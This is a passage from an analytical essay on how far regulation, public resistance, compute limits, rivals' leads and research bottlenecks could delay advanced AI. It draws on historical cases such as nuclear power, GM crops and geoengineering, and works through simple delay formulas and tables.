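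| Nuclear power | Regulators and worried voters | Mainly diffusion | 35 years without a new start, only partly because of rules | Mainly the United States | Not clearly over |
| New medicines | Congress and the FDA | Both | Several years per drug since 1962 | The United States and its suppliers | Not over, but eased in emergencies |
| Genetically modified crops | Governments, courts and campaigners | Diffusion and some applied research | Since 1998 in Europe | The EU and the Philippines | Not over, but looser for edited plants from 2028 |
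| Electric motors in factories | Nobody deliberately | Diffusion | 15 to 20 years | American industry | New factories |
| Data centres | Towns, states and a grid operator | Supply of compute | Mostly months | Parts of the United States | Not over |
| Frontier AI | The laboratories, and American export officials | Frontier development | Days to weeks at the laboratories, some months in China | Single companies, and China | Security repairs at the laboratories |

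Most of the long delays were local and slowed the spread of existing technologies. Saxony went without a loom that Dutch weavers already had, and European farmers went without maize that Americans were growing. Medicines are the main exception. A drug is not finished until someone has tested it on people, so rules about testing also slow the development of new ones. The pauses at the AI laboratories were short, but all of them came in the second half of 2026, so they are weak evidence of how long later ones could last.

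### Conditions that helped resistance last

Resistance to a technology tends to last when the people who would gain from it are scattered. The children who might have benefited from Golden Rice could not lobby a Philippine court, while AIDS patients got faster drug approvals once they organised. But organised beneficiaries get their way quickly only if their opponents are weaker. AT&T had money, lawyers and a great deal to gain from mobile phones, yet it waited about five years because Motorola and the small telephone companies had an equally clear interest in stopping it.

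Resistance can also last when many bodies can refuse, depending on how their decisions combine. A GM crop in Europe needed agreement at every stage, so a single refusal could stop it, whereas an American data centre needs only one willing town. If five towns each have an independent 20 per cent chance of agreeing, the developer has about a two-thirds chance of finding at least one that will (1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67). Factory owners took 15 to 20 years to make good use of electric motors, even though nobody outside the factory could block them.

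Visible accidents often start resistance or strengthen it. The thalidomide disaster led Congress to pass the 1962 drug law. AI Impacts notes that opponents of nuclear power still cite the Fukushima disaster of 2011, and that opponents of challenge trials cite the Tuskegee study, in which American officials left Black men's syphilis untreated for decades. It is hard to tell how much opposition such events cause, because people who already oppose a technology will look for memorable examples. Europe has kept nearly all GM crops out of its fields for more than 25 years, even though they have caused no comparable accident.

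A large physical site makes a technology easier to control. Nobody can hide a reactor, whereas British customs officers struggled to recognise the parts of a spinning machine. But the FDA has controlled new medicines for decades even though pills are small, because a company cannot make much money from a drug it has to sell in secret. An authority therefore must be able to see and block some step the developer cannot skip, whether or not that step takes up much space. Officials can easily find a data centre, but AI Impacts points out that it may be difficult to tell whether it is training an AI or updating a search engine.

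The last condition is a lack of rival jurisdictions. Württemberg's guilds survived for centuries behind trade barriers, while the ribbon loom spread where towns competed for the same customers. Nuclear power does not fit this pattern, because American companies built almost no reactors while South Korea and China built them cheaply. Foreign success weakens resistance only when the people resisting lose something because of it, and a Korean power station cannot take customers from an American one.

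Frontier AI meets few of these conditions. Much of the gain goes to a handful of rich companies, China is close behind, and no American agency has to approve a model before a company trains it. However, frontier AI does need large sites, and there have been several alarming accidents. This comparison suggests that resistance to AI would be easier to start than to sustain, unless a new law created a body with the power to refuse approval.

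### Geoengineering and the question of who gains

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which people could have expected a substantial gain from a technology but held back because of harms that would not fall directly on them. By October 2023 the group had investigated nuclear power, human challenge trials and geoengineering. The group's *Incentivized technologies not pursued* puts the value that people gave up at $1–10 billion a year for nuclear power and $1–10 trillion in total for Covid-19 challenge trials. The second figure is doubtful, since researchers probably could not have prepared the trials in time to save months.

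Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting a little sunlight back into space. The best-known method is to release fine particles into the stratosphere, as large volcanic eruptions do. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates that this would cost $1–10 billion a year and bring the world benefits of roughly $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century.

Opponents have worked at three levels, and success at each level prevents the next:

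1. **Papers.** Before 2006, scientists treated the subject as taboo and published one or two papers on it a year. Paul Crutzen, a Nobel Prize-winning atmospheric chemist, then broke the taboo, and by 2009 more than 50 were appearing each year.
2. **Outdoor experiments.** Researchers proposed two between 2010 and early 2023, and neither took place. Most climate scientists opposed such work, so funding was scarce, and environmental groups campaigned against particular projects.
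3. **Use.** Large countries are unwilling to try geoengineering without the evidence that outdoor experiments would provide.

Opposition to solar geoengineering remained strong in 2026, though it was not universal. Mathur (2026), in *Why blocking sunlight to cool Earth is becoming a global policy concern*, reports that Harvard had cancelled its experiment and that a United Nations assessment had found no scientific support for treating the method as a viable response to climate change. An American start-up had released balloons carrying only about 0.1 tonnes of sulphur dioxide. The University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026) presents research finding that international law weighs against using the technology. But David Keith, a geophysicist at the University of Chicago, thinks 25 years of research have revealed few significant new risks and that the harms of modest use look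 small compared with the benefits, according to *Solar geoengineering has no ‘showstopper’ risks, scientist tells New York panel* (2026).

Resistance has clearly delayed outdoor geoengineering experiments, but it is much less clear that it has delayed the technology's use. Rick Korzekwa, who summarised the project's lessons for AI Impacts, is not surprised that nobody has used geoengineering yet, because it would work within months or years and the harm from warming is not yet very great. He finds the lack of research harder to explain.

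Korzekwa also doubts that anyone was tempted by the full sums involved, because it is uncertain who could have captured the value. The case study puts a large country's net gain from geoengineering at around $10 billion a year, between a hundredth and a thousandth of the benefit to the world. A coastal city could protect itself with sea walls for the same money or less. Similarly, Pfizer and Moderna might have gained little from selling their Covid-19 vaccines two months earlier, regardless of how many lives that would have saved. Korzekwa calls this uncertainty the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation.

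He is probably right, and this makes the cases a poor guide to AI. He expected AI's value to be easier to capture than that of nuclear power or geoengineering, and the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic has since supported this. The taboo would also be hard to copy, because it worked on a small field in which few people had yet built careers, and AI research passed that stage long ago.

Geoengineering may soon offer a better test of competition. Lazard's *Planetary Power* (2026) finds that governments and companies increasingly seem to pursue it for strategic advantage. If that is right, Vinge's argument implies that resistance to geoengineering will weaken. The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports that rogue actors are unlikely to take control of the climate, so the competitive pressure would have to come mainly from established powers.

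### Nuclear energy or nuclear weapons

People who expect regulation to slow AI often cite nuclear energy. Erdil and Besiroglu think nuclear weapons are the better comparison. They were asking whether AI could bring explosive growth, which they define as world output growing by more than 30 per cent a year.

Erdil and Besiroglu accept that governments have some ways to prevent explosive growth. Officials could limit very large training runs, and should be able to enforce the limits for some time because these runs need so much hardware. They could also forbid the use of AI in places such as courtrooms, or use copyright law to keep data from developers. But AI that could do most human work might multiply output many times over and give its owner an overwhelming military advantage. Countries therefore have the kind of incentive that led some of them to build nuclear weapons despite treaties.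 Erdil and Besiroglu judge it "unlikely" that regulation will block explosive growth.

This verdict is narrow, because regulation would block explosive growth in their sense only if it kept growth near its historical rate for several decades. They accept that regulation may delay AI's economic effects, so a ten-year delay would be consistent with their view.

The record of nuclear arms control is also better than the comparison suggests. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. More than sixty years later there are nine. Heninger, in his essay for AI Impacts, adds that nobody has exploded a more powerful bomb than the one the Soviet Union tested in 1961, and thinks test bans probably helped. (Armed forces also had less use for enormous bombs once their missiles became accurate.)

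However, these treaties mostly restrained countries that did not yet have the bomb. No treaty slowed the United States or the Soviet Union while they were building their first bombs. If AI resembles nuclear weapons, controls should hold back followers far more than leaders. American chip controls have had roughly this effect on China, but an intelligence explosion would probably begin with the leaders.

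Two years later Erdil and Besiroglu took a stronger position with Matthew Barnett, their colleague at Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) argues that barriers to a technology that offers quick and overwhelming advantages "will only delay the inevitable". In their view, Americans could give up nuclear energy because coal and gas do nearly the same job, but nothing can replace nuclear weapons or AI.

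Having no substitute does not protect a technology from delay. A patient with an untreatable disease has no substitute for a new drug, but regulators still make that patient wait years for it. Patients do get most useful drugs eventually, which fits the claim that resistance can only delay a technology. Barnett and his co-authors admit that human cloning looks like a counterexample, but answer that cloning would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage.

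Drago objects in *Technocalvinism* that nobody could refute the theory. If a deliberate effort brings a technology early, as with the Moon landings, the theory's supporters can say that the technology offered no decisive advantage, and they can say the same of any technology that people leave undeveloped. The objection is fair unless they say beforehand how large the advantage must be and how soon it must appear. They come close to doing so for AI by predicting that any nation that refuses it will quickly fall far behind, but this can be tested only after a country has refused AI.

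### Heninger's case for a long delay

Heninger expects a more ordinary outcome. American companies stopped building nuclear reactors without a war, an economic collapse or a police state, and he thinks regulation could stifle AI in the same way while the rest of the economy carries on.

He argues that policymakers do not know whether the promised gains from AI are real, and that promoters of other technologies make similar promises. The Soviet finance minister could dismiss a national computer network for this reason. By 2026 the argument was weaker for AI, because AI companies' revenue was strong evidence of commercial value, though not of explosive growth. Governments may also act before they have economic proof. US officials had already decided that AI mattered for national security when the Commerce Department restricted chip sales to China in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released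 ChatGPT.

Heninger claims that centres of innovation seldom move abroad when regulation crushes them. The earlier cases give this mixed support, since work on molten-salt reactors did not move for decades but some plant research did move. AI research would not need to move, because China already has laboratories about seven months behind American ones. They might slow down without American models to learn from, but they would not have to build an industry from nothing. Heninger concedes that AI research is easier to do remotely than work on most other new technologies.

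His point about the supply chain is stronger. Several stages of making the most advanced AI hardware depend on one or a few companies. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of those chips. A few governments acting together could therefore limit the supply of AI hardware. DeepSeek's failed attempt to train a model on Huawei's chips suggests that replacements are hard to find.

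But this control weakens as developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing power. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in computer vision halved every 9 to 16 months. At that rate, the requirement falls tenfold in about two and a half to four and a half years. A government that banned training runs above 10²⁷ operations would have to lower the limit to 10²⁶ within that time to keep the same abilities out of reach. The limit would eventually cover ordinary computers, and enforcing it would require far more surveillance.

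Peter Barnett (2026), a different Barnett from the one cited earlier, warns in *The Closing Window* that better algorithms, the spread of hardware and the release of dangerous models could leave governments unable to restrain AI, and that governments might not know when they had passed that point. Heninger was less worried about algorithms in 2023. He expected them to improve much more slowly during a long pause, because money and talent would go to other industries. This is plausible if the pause covers every leading country, but if it covers only one, researchers elsewhere will keep finding improvements.

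### Whether a ratchet could last for decades

According to Heninger's essay for AI Impacts, Matthew Barnett argued before he wrote the Mechanize essay that a regulatory ratchet within existing institutions might stop AI research for 50 years, though a 1,000-year pause would need something more dramatic. This is compatible with his later claim that barriers only delay, but a 50-year delay would matter a great deal to anyone alive today.

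Temporary halts sometimes become permanent. In March 2011, after the Fukushima accident, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on its plan to keep reactors running longer. Parliament then voted to phase out nuclear power, and the last reactors closed in April 2023. Other halts end as planned. In 1974 biologists suspended some experiments that combined DNA from different species, then resumed them within about two years under new safety rules.

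The biologists could resume because they had agreed on which precautions were sufficient. AI researchers have no such agreement. If a law allowed training to restart only after a company had proved its next model safe, the halt could last for a very long time, because nobody yet knows how to prove that. One reason the 2026 pauses ended quickly is that the companies judged for themselves when they had done enough.

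Heninger writes that most of the historical evidence is for global pauses of about 50 years, but his examples do not support this very well. The halt in building reactors was mainly American. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and secretly went on developing them. He also lists Project Orion, a plan for a spacecraft propelled by nuclear explosions, which governments might have abandoned without any treaty. National halts lasting decades are well documented, but there is much less evidence of rival powers jointly giving something up for that long when they all expected to benefit from it.

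### The problem with famous cases

Each side in this dispute chose examples that support its view. Heninger lists technologies that institutions stopped. Barnett and colleagues list restrictions that failed, such as the American attempt to limit strong encryption in the 1990s, which collapsed within five years. AI Impacts found its cases by brainstorming, asking people and searching related writing. This method is a sensible way to learn how resistance works, but not how often it succeeds.

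Most of the eight cases in the table are well known because something went slowly or because people fought over it, which makes them an unreliable guide to how often resistance works. Suppose, with invented numbers, that opponents tried to stop 100 technologies and delayed 10 of them by more than a decade. A historian who knew about all 10 successes but only 10 of the 90 failures would conclude that resistance works half the time, when it works one time in ten. Historians can also underestimate resistance, because a project that a committee refuses at the start leaves little for them to find.

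A study of French labour law largely avoids the problem, because it covers firms whether or not anything notable happened to them. French firms with 50 or more employees must set up a works council and a health and safety committee and follow several other rules. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) uses records of 182,347 firms from 1994 to 2007 to test whether these rules discouraged invention. Larger firms were generally more likely to have patents, but the share with patents fell sharply just below the threshold.

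Firms that stay at 49 employees might be less inventive for other reasons, so the economists also looked at exporters whose foreign markets happened to grow. On average, a 10 per cent larger market led to about 1.1 per cent more patents. Firms with 45 to 49 employees responded much less, as one would expect if their owners did not want the firms to grow past the threshold.

In a model of the whole economy, the rules acted like an estimated 2.6 per cent tax on profits and reduced innovation by an estimated 5.7 per cent. That would lower annual growth from 1.7 to 1.6 per cent, so 50 years of growth would take about 53. These estimates depend on the model, but the dip below 50 employees is visible in the data.

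Aghion and colleagues found the harm only in patents for minor improvements. A firm that will cross the threshold anyway has reason to look for an invention large enough to justify the extra cost. The rules also shifted innovation towards labour-saving machines, so laws meant to protect workers may slightly encourage automation.

Even this evidence is not a random sample. The effects of such thresholds are often hard to see, and they show up in France because officials and unions enforce the rules strictly. The rules were also not meant to stop any technology, so they are a better guide to the everyday burden of regulation than to what a government could do if it tried to hold back AI. In this case, that burden slowed innovation by a few per cent.

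## How far a slowdown moves the date

A 30 per cent cut in the pace of AI research might delay advanced AI by a few months or by almost a decade. The delay depends on how much work remains when the cut begins, how long the cut lasts and whether rivals keep going. Simple formulas show how these factors combine, but their inputs are uncertain, so the worked examples are not forecasts.

### Temporary and permanent slowdowns

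Suppose developers lose a share *s* of their usual pace for *T* years. In that time, they do only (1 − *s*)*T* years' worth of work. If they return to their usual pace before they reach the goal, the delay is *sT* years, however far off the goal was. For example, two years at 30 per cent below the usual pace would delay the goal by 0.6 years, or about seven months.

If the slowdown lasts until they reach the goal, the remaining work takes *R*/(1 − *s*) years instead of *R*, a delay of *Rs*/(1 − *s*) years.

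| Share of pace lost | Delay if the goal was 5 years off | Delay if the goal was 20 years off |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6 years | 2.2 years |
| 30% | 2.1 years | 8.6 years |
| 50% | 5 years | 20 years |
| 90% | 45 years | 180 years |

Two people who agree that regulation slows research by 30 per cent may therefore disagree by more than six years about how long the delay will be, only because they disagree about when advanced AI would otherwise arrive.

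By the same formula, developers must cut their pace by a fraction *D*/(*R* + *D*) to gain *D* years. Amodei hopes for "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability. If those levels were five years away, this would require a permanent slowdown of 17 to 29 per cent. If they were one year away, it would require 50 to 67 per cent.

### Compute and software

AI improves because developers use more compute and because better algorithms and training data let them achieve more with the same compute. Researchers often multiply the amount of compute by this software efficiency to get "effective compute". Suppose that some goal needs 100,000 times today's effective compute, that training compute grows fivefold a year and that software efficiency grows threefold. Effective compute then grows 15-fold a year, and the goal is log(100,000)/log(15) ≈ 4.25 years away. If a law limited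 compute growth to twofold a year, effective compute would grow sixfold a year and the goal would be 6.43 years away, a delay of about 2.2 years.

The fivefold figure is well supported. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives it as the average for leading language models since 2020, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the same rate. The software figure is much less certain. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about threefold a year from the falling price of running models, which may not match gains in training efficiency. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho reviews the estimates and settles on about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold, though he admits that his answer could easily change.

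The table keeps the invented goal of a 100,000-fold increase and varies the software rate across Ho's range.

| Yearly growth in software efficiency | Years to goal if compute grows 5× a year | Years to goal if compute grows 2× a year | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 5.0 | 8.3 | 3.3 |
| 3× | 4.3 | 6.4 | 2.2 |
| 10× | 2.9 | 3.8 | 0.9 |
| 50× | 2.1 | 2.5 | 0.4 |

If software improves as fast as Ho thinks, the same limit on compute causes less than half the delay.

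Even without a new law, compute may also stop growing fivefold a year. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* explains that OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute has grown faster than this because rising revenue and investment let them take a larger share of the chips, but that this could end within a few years. Longer training runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, but Epoch AI expects runs to reach their most economical length, about nine months, by around 2027. Further growth would then need more chips, and Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a factory for the most advanced chips takes four to five years to build.

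If compute grew 2.5-fold without a law, instead of fivefold, the goal in the first example would be 5.7 years away, and a law that held growth to twofold would add only 0.7 years. Anyone who measured the law's delay against the old fivefold trend would overestimate it by a factor of three.

### Why software may slow when compute does

These examples assume that software keeps improving at the same rate whatever happens to compute. That is doubtful, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what would follow if compute for experiments were the only thing that limited research. Their model has two equations:

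- *Y* = *F*(*AC*). Here *Y* is the length of task that an AI system can complete half the time, *C* is training compute, and *A* is the efficiency of the algorithms.
- d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1 − *β*) × *E*^*λ*. Here *E* is the compute used for experiments, *λ* measures how much extra compute speeds up research, and *β* measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

In the long run, the growth rate of *A* is *λ*/*β* times that of *E*. If a company halves the growth rate of all its research compute, its algorithms' efficiency also grows half as fast, and so does the length of task its AI can complete.

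In the first worked example, reducing compute growth from fivefold to twofold a year is a 57 per cent cut on a logarithmic scale. If software growth slowed by the same proportion, it would fall from threefold to 1.6-fold a year. The goal would then be 9.9 years away, a delay of 5.6 years instead of 2.2.

Whitfill and his co-authors applied their model to OpenAI's spending plans, in which compute grows more slowly from about 2028. They found that an AI system that succeeds at month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. One that succeeds 80 per cent of the time would arrive seven years later than it would without the slowdown. The delay is longer for the more reliable system because more of the work needed to reach it falls in the slow period.

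Both 2029 and 2033 now look too late. In the model, task length doubles every seven months, but METR's January 2026 figures show it doubling about every three months since 2024.

To test the model, Whitfill and colleagues compared AI systems of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in a family share the same algorithms, so differences between them should mostly come from compute. As predicted, task length rose with compute in roughly a straight line on a logarithmic scale, though the line flattened somewhat at the top. They do not consider this decisive. The result supports their first equation but does not show that research depends only on compute for experiments.

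Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give another reason why software progress might slow. They retrained small models without particular improvements and found that most of the improvements had each saved less than half the compute. They estimated that two changes accounted for 88 per cent of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct (again on a logarithmic scale). One was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

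The compute savings from both changes grow with scale. In experiments, the transformer needed about an eighth of the compute of an older design to reach a modest level of performance, and about a twenty-ninth to reach a higher one. Much of the apparently steady progress from new algorithms may therefore come from using a few old ones at larger scale, and a limit on compute would stop those gains too.

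But Gundlach and his colleagues trained very small models. Ho points out that they had to extrapolate across a 100,000-fold increase in compute to reach the scale of large models. He also notes that AI improved in the year before his review without much growth in training compute, and better data would explain this more easily. On this evidence, the limit in the worked example would probably cause a delay of between 2.2 and 5.6 years.

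Sudden cuts in compute affect progress differently from slower growth in compute. *How slower does takeoff go with 10x less compute*, published in July 2026, simulates a company that loses nine-tenths of its research compute just as AI takes over its programming. Progress takes about six times as long, with an 80 per cent interval of 3.5 to 8 times. The pace falls tenfold at first, but software improvements slow by less than that, and the pace partly recovers as they make each remaining calculation more useful. If the cut comes two years earlier, progress takes about five times as long. The American limits on data centres in 2026 were far smaller, and mostly postponed a few gigawatts by some months.

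### What carries on during a pause

If a share *k* of normal progress continues during a pause of *P* years, the pause delays the singularity by *P*(1 − *k*) years. Progress here includes anything that developers can use afterwards, such as new chips.

Suppose a law stops all training for a year, but companies keep building data centres and can use them as soon as the pause ends. If compute grows fivefold while software improves threefold, compute supplies log(5)/log(15), or 59 per cent, of the progress. The pause would then cause a delay of about five months, because only the software gains are lost. If researchers could still do half their usual work on algorithms, the delay would be about two and a half months.

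They would probably recover less than this. A company with no new models to sell might earn less and order fewer chips, and even a company with plenty of chips needs months to train a large model.

A stricter pause would leave companies less able to catch up afterwards. *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), by AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*, suggests that a government could require companies to use all their compute to serve customers. The group expects that people would still find ways to run existing models more cheaply, and that companies might prepare training data in advance. It also warns that a long international pause could leave large amounts of compute idle, which would make progress extremely fast if the agreement collapsed.

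A pause can also delay research by more than its own length if it leads to restrictions that slow later work. OpenAI's 11-day pause in September 2026 by itself delayed the company's research by at most 11 days. But if the company had five years of work left before some goal, and the restrictions it adopted during the pause permanently reduced its pace by 5 per cent, they would add another three months.

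### How much a rival's lead allows

If the leading developer pauses and its closest rival keeps up its old pace, the world reaches the goal later by the leader's head start, *L*, or by the length of the pause, whichever is shorter. The delay can exceed *L* only if the rival's progress depends on the leader.

Recent estimates of the American lead over China range from about four months to a year:

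- AI Futures Project put the overall lead at four to eight months in August 2026.
- In May, Amodei said that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that ten weeks later the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that rivalled leading American ones on important benchmarks. Those benchmarks do not necessarily measure the abilities Amodei meant.
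- Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and many of which are Chinese, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap in scores was 8 points, which is nearly seven months of progress at the usual 14 points a year.
- Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the gap in hacking ability between open-weight and closed models at six to seven months in October.

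A single company's lead is usually shorter. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by two points, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. That is less than two months of progress, so OpenAI could not have delayed the frontier for long by stopping on its own.

Leads are short even though followers have much less compute, because the compute needed to match an existing model falls quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies Minimax and Zhipu AI together. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a research institute worried about AI risk, estimates that the compute needed falls 60-fold each year, or 16-fold using the median of its data. At those rates, a company with a tenth of the leader's compute could match the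 leader's current model in 7 to 10 months.

One reason for this speed is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a better one. Distillation can help a rival quickly approach a leader that has stopped, but not go further. Rivals also benefit from methods that American researchers discover. The AI Futures Project therefore estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted, even though the lead is only four to eight months. This implies that Chinese developers would progress at one-third to two-thirds of their usual pace without new American models and research.

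Suppose the leader is *R* years from the goal and *L* years ahead of its rival when it stops for good. If the rival then loses a share *d* of its pace, it catches up after *L*/(1 − *d*) years and reaches the goal after (*R* + *L*)/(1 − *d*) years. With *R* = 3 years, *L* = 6 months and *d* = 0.5, that is seven years instead of three, so the delay could be several times the leader's lead. But the rival might not stay slow, because money and researchers would probably move to it once it took the lead.

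The group does not expect the United States to wait that long, because it assumes that American companies would speed up again when China was about to overtake them. It therefore thinks domestic limits could cause a delay of "at most a year or so", while international agreements could cause one of years and perhaps decades.

### Bottlenecks

Some steps may stay slow however good AI becomes. Suppose a tenth of a project's time today goes on steps that must happen at institutional speed. If AI makes everything else 100 times as fast, a ten-year project still takes a year for those steps and about a month for the rest. Even infinitely fast AI could only make the project ten times as fast.

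Erdil and Besiroglu get a much larger number from a similar starting point. In their model, AI automates all but a fraction *f* of tasks, and economic output rises by a factor of *f*^((1 − *ρ*)/*ρ*). *ρ* measures how well more of one task makes up for less of another, and it is negative when tasks are poor substitutes. With *f* = 0.1 and *ρ* = −1, output rises 100-fold.

The results differ because Erdil and Besiroglu assume workers can change jobs. Their formula equals *f*^(1/*ρ*) × 1/*f*, which is 10 × 10 in this example. If everyone stayed in the same job, output would rise tenfold, as in the simple calculation. It rises another tenfold because workers replaced by AI move to the remaining tasks, which then have ten times as many workers.

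Extra workers help clear a backlog, so an agency with ten times as many reviewers could get through its permit applications much faster. But extra workers do little when people have to wait for something to happen. Ten times as many doctors could not finish a three-year osteoporosis trial in four months. For trials and notice periods, the tenfold limit is the better guide.

Erdil and Besiroglu are cautious about their figure. They assume that AI provides unlimited labour for every task it automates. If AI provided only nine times as much labour as people do now, output could not rise more than tenfold. They also have no strong reason to think that *f* is below 0.25. At that value, with the same *ρ*, output would rise 16-fold.

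They also concede that the increase might take a long time. A 100-fold rise over ten years is growth of 58 per cent a year. If institutions stretched it over 18 years or more, growth would stay below the 30 per cent a year that Erdil and Besiroglu call explosive, though the world would end up just as rich.

A slow step delays a project only if something else has to wait for it. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build. If a permit takes a year, but the developer can order transformers and turbines in the meantime and they also take a year to arrive, the permit may not delay the project. Adding up the length of every approval therefore exaggerates the delay.

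### When AI speeds up its own development

Whether an intelligence explosion speeds up or dies out depends partly on a number *r*, which Ho explains in his review. Each time the total research ever done doubles, software efficiency doubles *r* times. The process can accelerate when *r* is above 1, and estimates fall on both sides of 1.

Suppose AI does all the research, and each doubling of software efficiency doubles its research speed. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the previous one. With *r* = 0.5, each takes twice as long as the last, and progress slows. With *r* = 2, each takes about 71 per cent as long, and infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time.

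The next table shows how a bottleneck changes the second case. The first doubling takes a year, and in the right-hand column a tenth of that year goes to a step that every later doubling must repeat and that always takes the same time.

| | No bottleneck | Fixed step of about five weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the 5th doubling | 3 months | 4 months |
| Time for the 10th doubling | 16 days | 51 days |
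| Time for the 20th doubling | 12 hours | 37 days |
| Total for the first 10 doublings | 3.3 years | 4.0 years |
| Total for the first 20 doublings | 3.4 years | 5.1 years |

The fixed step delays a 1,000-fold improvement by only eight months, but it lengthens the wait for a further 1,000-fold improvement from about five weeks to more than a year. A bottleneck of this size only slightly delays the start of an intelligence explosion but gives people much more time once it is under way.

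Some proposed rules would add such a step on purpose. The AI Futures Project suggests letting companies use an AI for AI research only if its training finished at least, say, nine months earlier. It points out that this would have the largest effect if progress would otherwise be very fast, so someone who doubts that AI will accelerate its own development should expect the rule to have little effect. Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days works similarly.

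Other bottlenecks would exist without any rule. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* includes a calculation in which AI researchers can only partly make up for a shortage of compute. The parameter *ρ* sets how well they can do so. With *ρ* = −0.2 and fixed compute, even an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers could speed up progress by at most about 30 times. That matches a formula that gives compute and researchers equal weight, where the ceiling is 0.5^(1/*ρ*), or 32. With *ρ* = −1 the ceiling is only 2, so it depends heavily on *ρ*, which nobody has measured well. In this formula the ceiling is also proportional to compute, so a government that cut the laboratories' compute to a tenth would also cut the ceiling to a tenth.

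Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* finds that researchers needed large amounts of compute to develop and test the most important past algorithms, which gives some historical support for a compute bottleneck. Ho also expects strong compute bottlenecks, though he does not think they rule out an explosion.

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, identifies a different limit. Doubling all of a factory's inputs can at least double its output, but if two research teams do the same work, the second discovery is mostly worthless. Millions of AI researchers would therefore speed up progress only if someone could divide the work among them and combine the results. *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, a commentary on his report, adds that this limit does not apply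 to economic growth from robots that replace human workers, because two robots can make twice as much as one.

If these natural bottlenecks are strong, progress will be slower than many forecasts of an explosion assume, even if institutions do nothing to slow it. Some of the delay that people expect institutions to cause would then happen anyway.

### Forecasts with and without resistance

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, made an early attempt to include political and social obstacles in a forecast. They defined transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. They listed the steps needed to reach it by 2043, estimated the chance of each one if the earlier steps succeeded, and multiplied the estimates to get 0.4 per cent.

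Political and social obstacles were probably not the main reason the estimate was so low. Even if they had cut it by two-thirds, removing them would raise it only to 1.2 per cent. The method also treats each obstacle as either preventing AGI by 2043 or not. A five-year delay would therefore change the answer for someone who expected AGI in 2040, but not for someone who expected it in 2030.

Erdil and Besiroglu give about even odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100, and they name regulation as one reason for their uncertainty. A ten-year delay would hardly affect their forecast because 2100 is so far away.

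The AI Futures Project no longer tries to account for resistance in its forecasts. In its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), the group explains that its documents had implied an adjustment for government slowdowns, but its forecasters had not thought much about it and some had assumed no slowdown at all. Its forecasts now give the dates it would expect if development went as fast as technically feasible, so they are estimates of *R*.

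The main milestone in these forecasts is the Automated Coder, an AI so good at programming that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using it. The forecasters' median dates range from 2027 to 2030. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, notes that progress has been about 75 per cent as fast as in *AI 2027*, which would put the milestone in mid-2027. At 60 per cent of that speed, it would come in early 2028. Brendan Halstead is more cautious, giving a 60 per cent chance that it arrives by January 2030 and an 80 per cent chance by January 2035.

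An estimate of the real-world date has to include a delay. If the milestone would otherwise come in January 2030, a permanent 30 per cent slowdown beginning in December 2026 would move it to about the spring of 2031. If it would otherwise come in mid-2027, the same slowdown would add only about three months.
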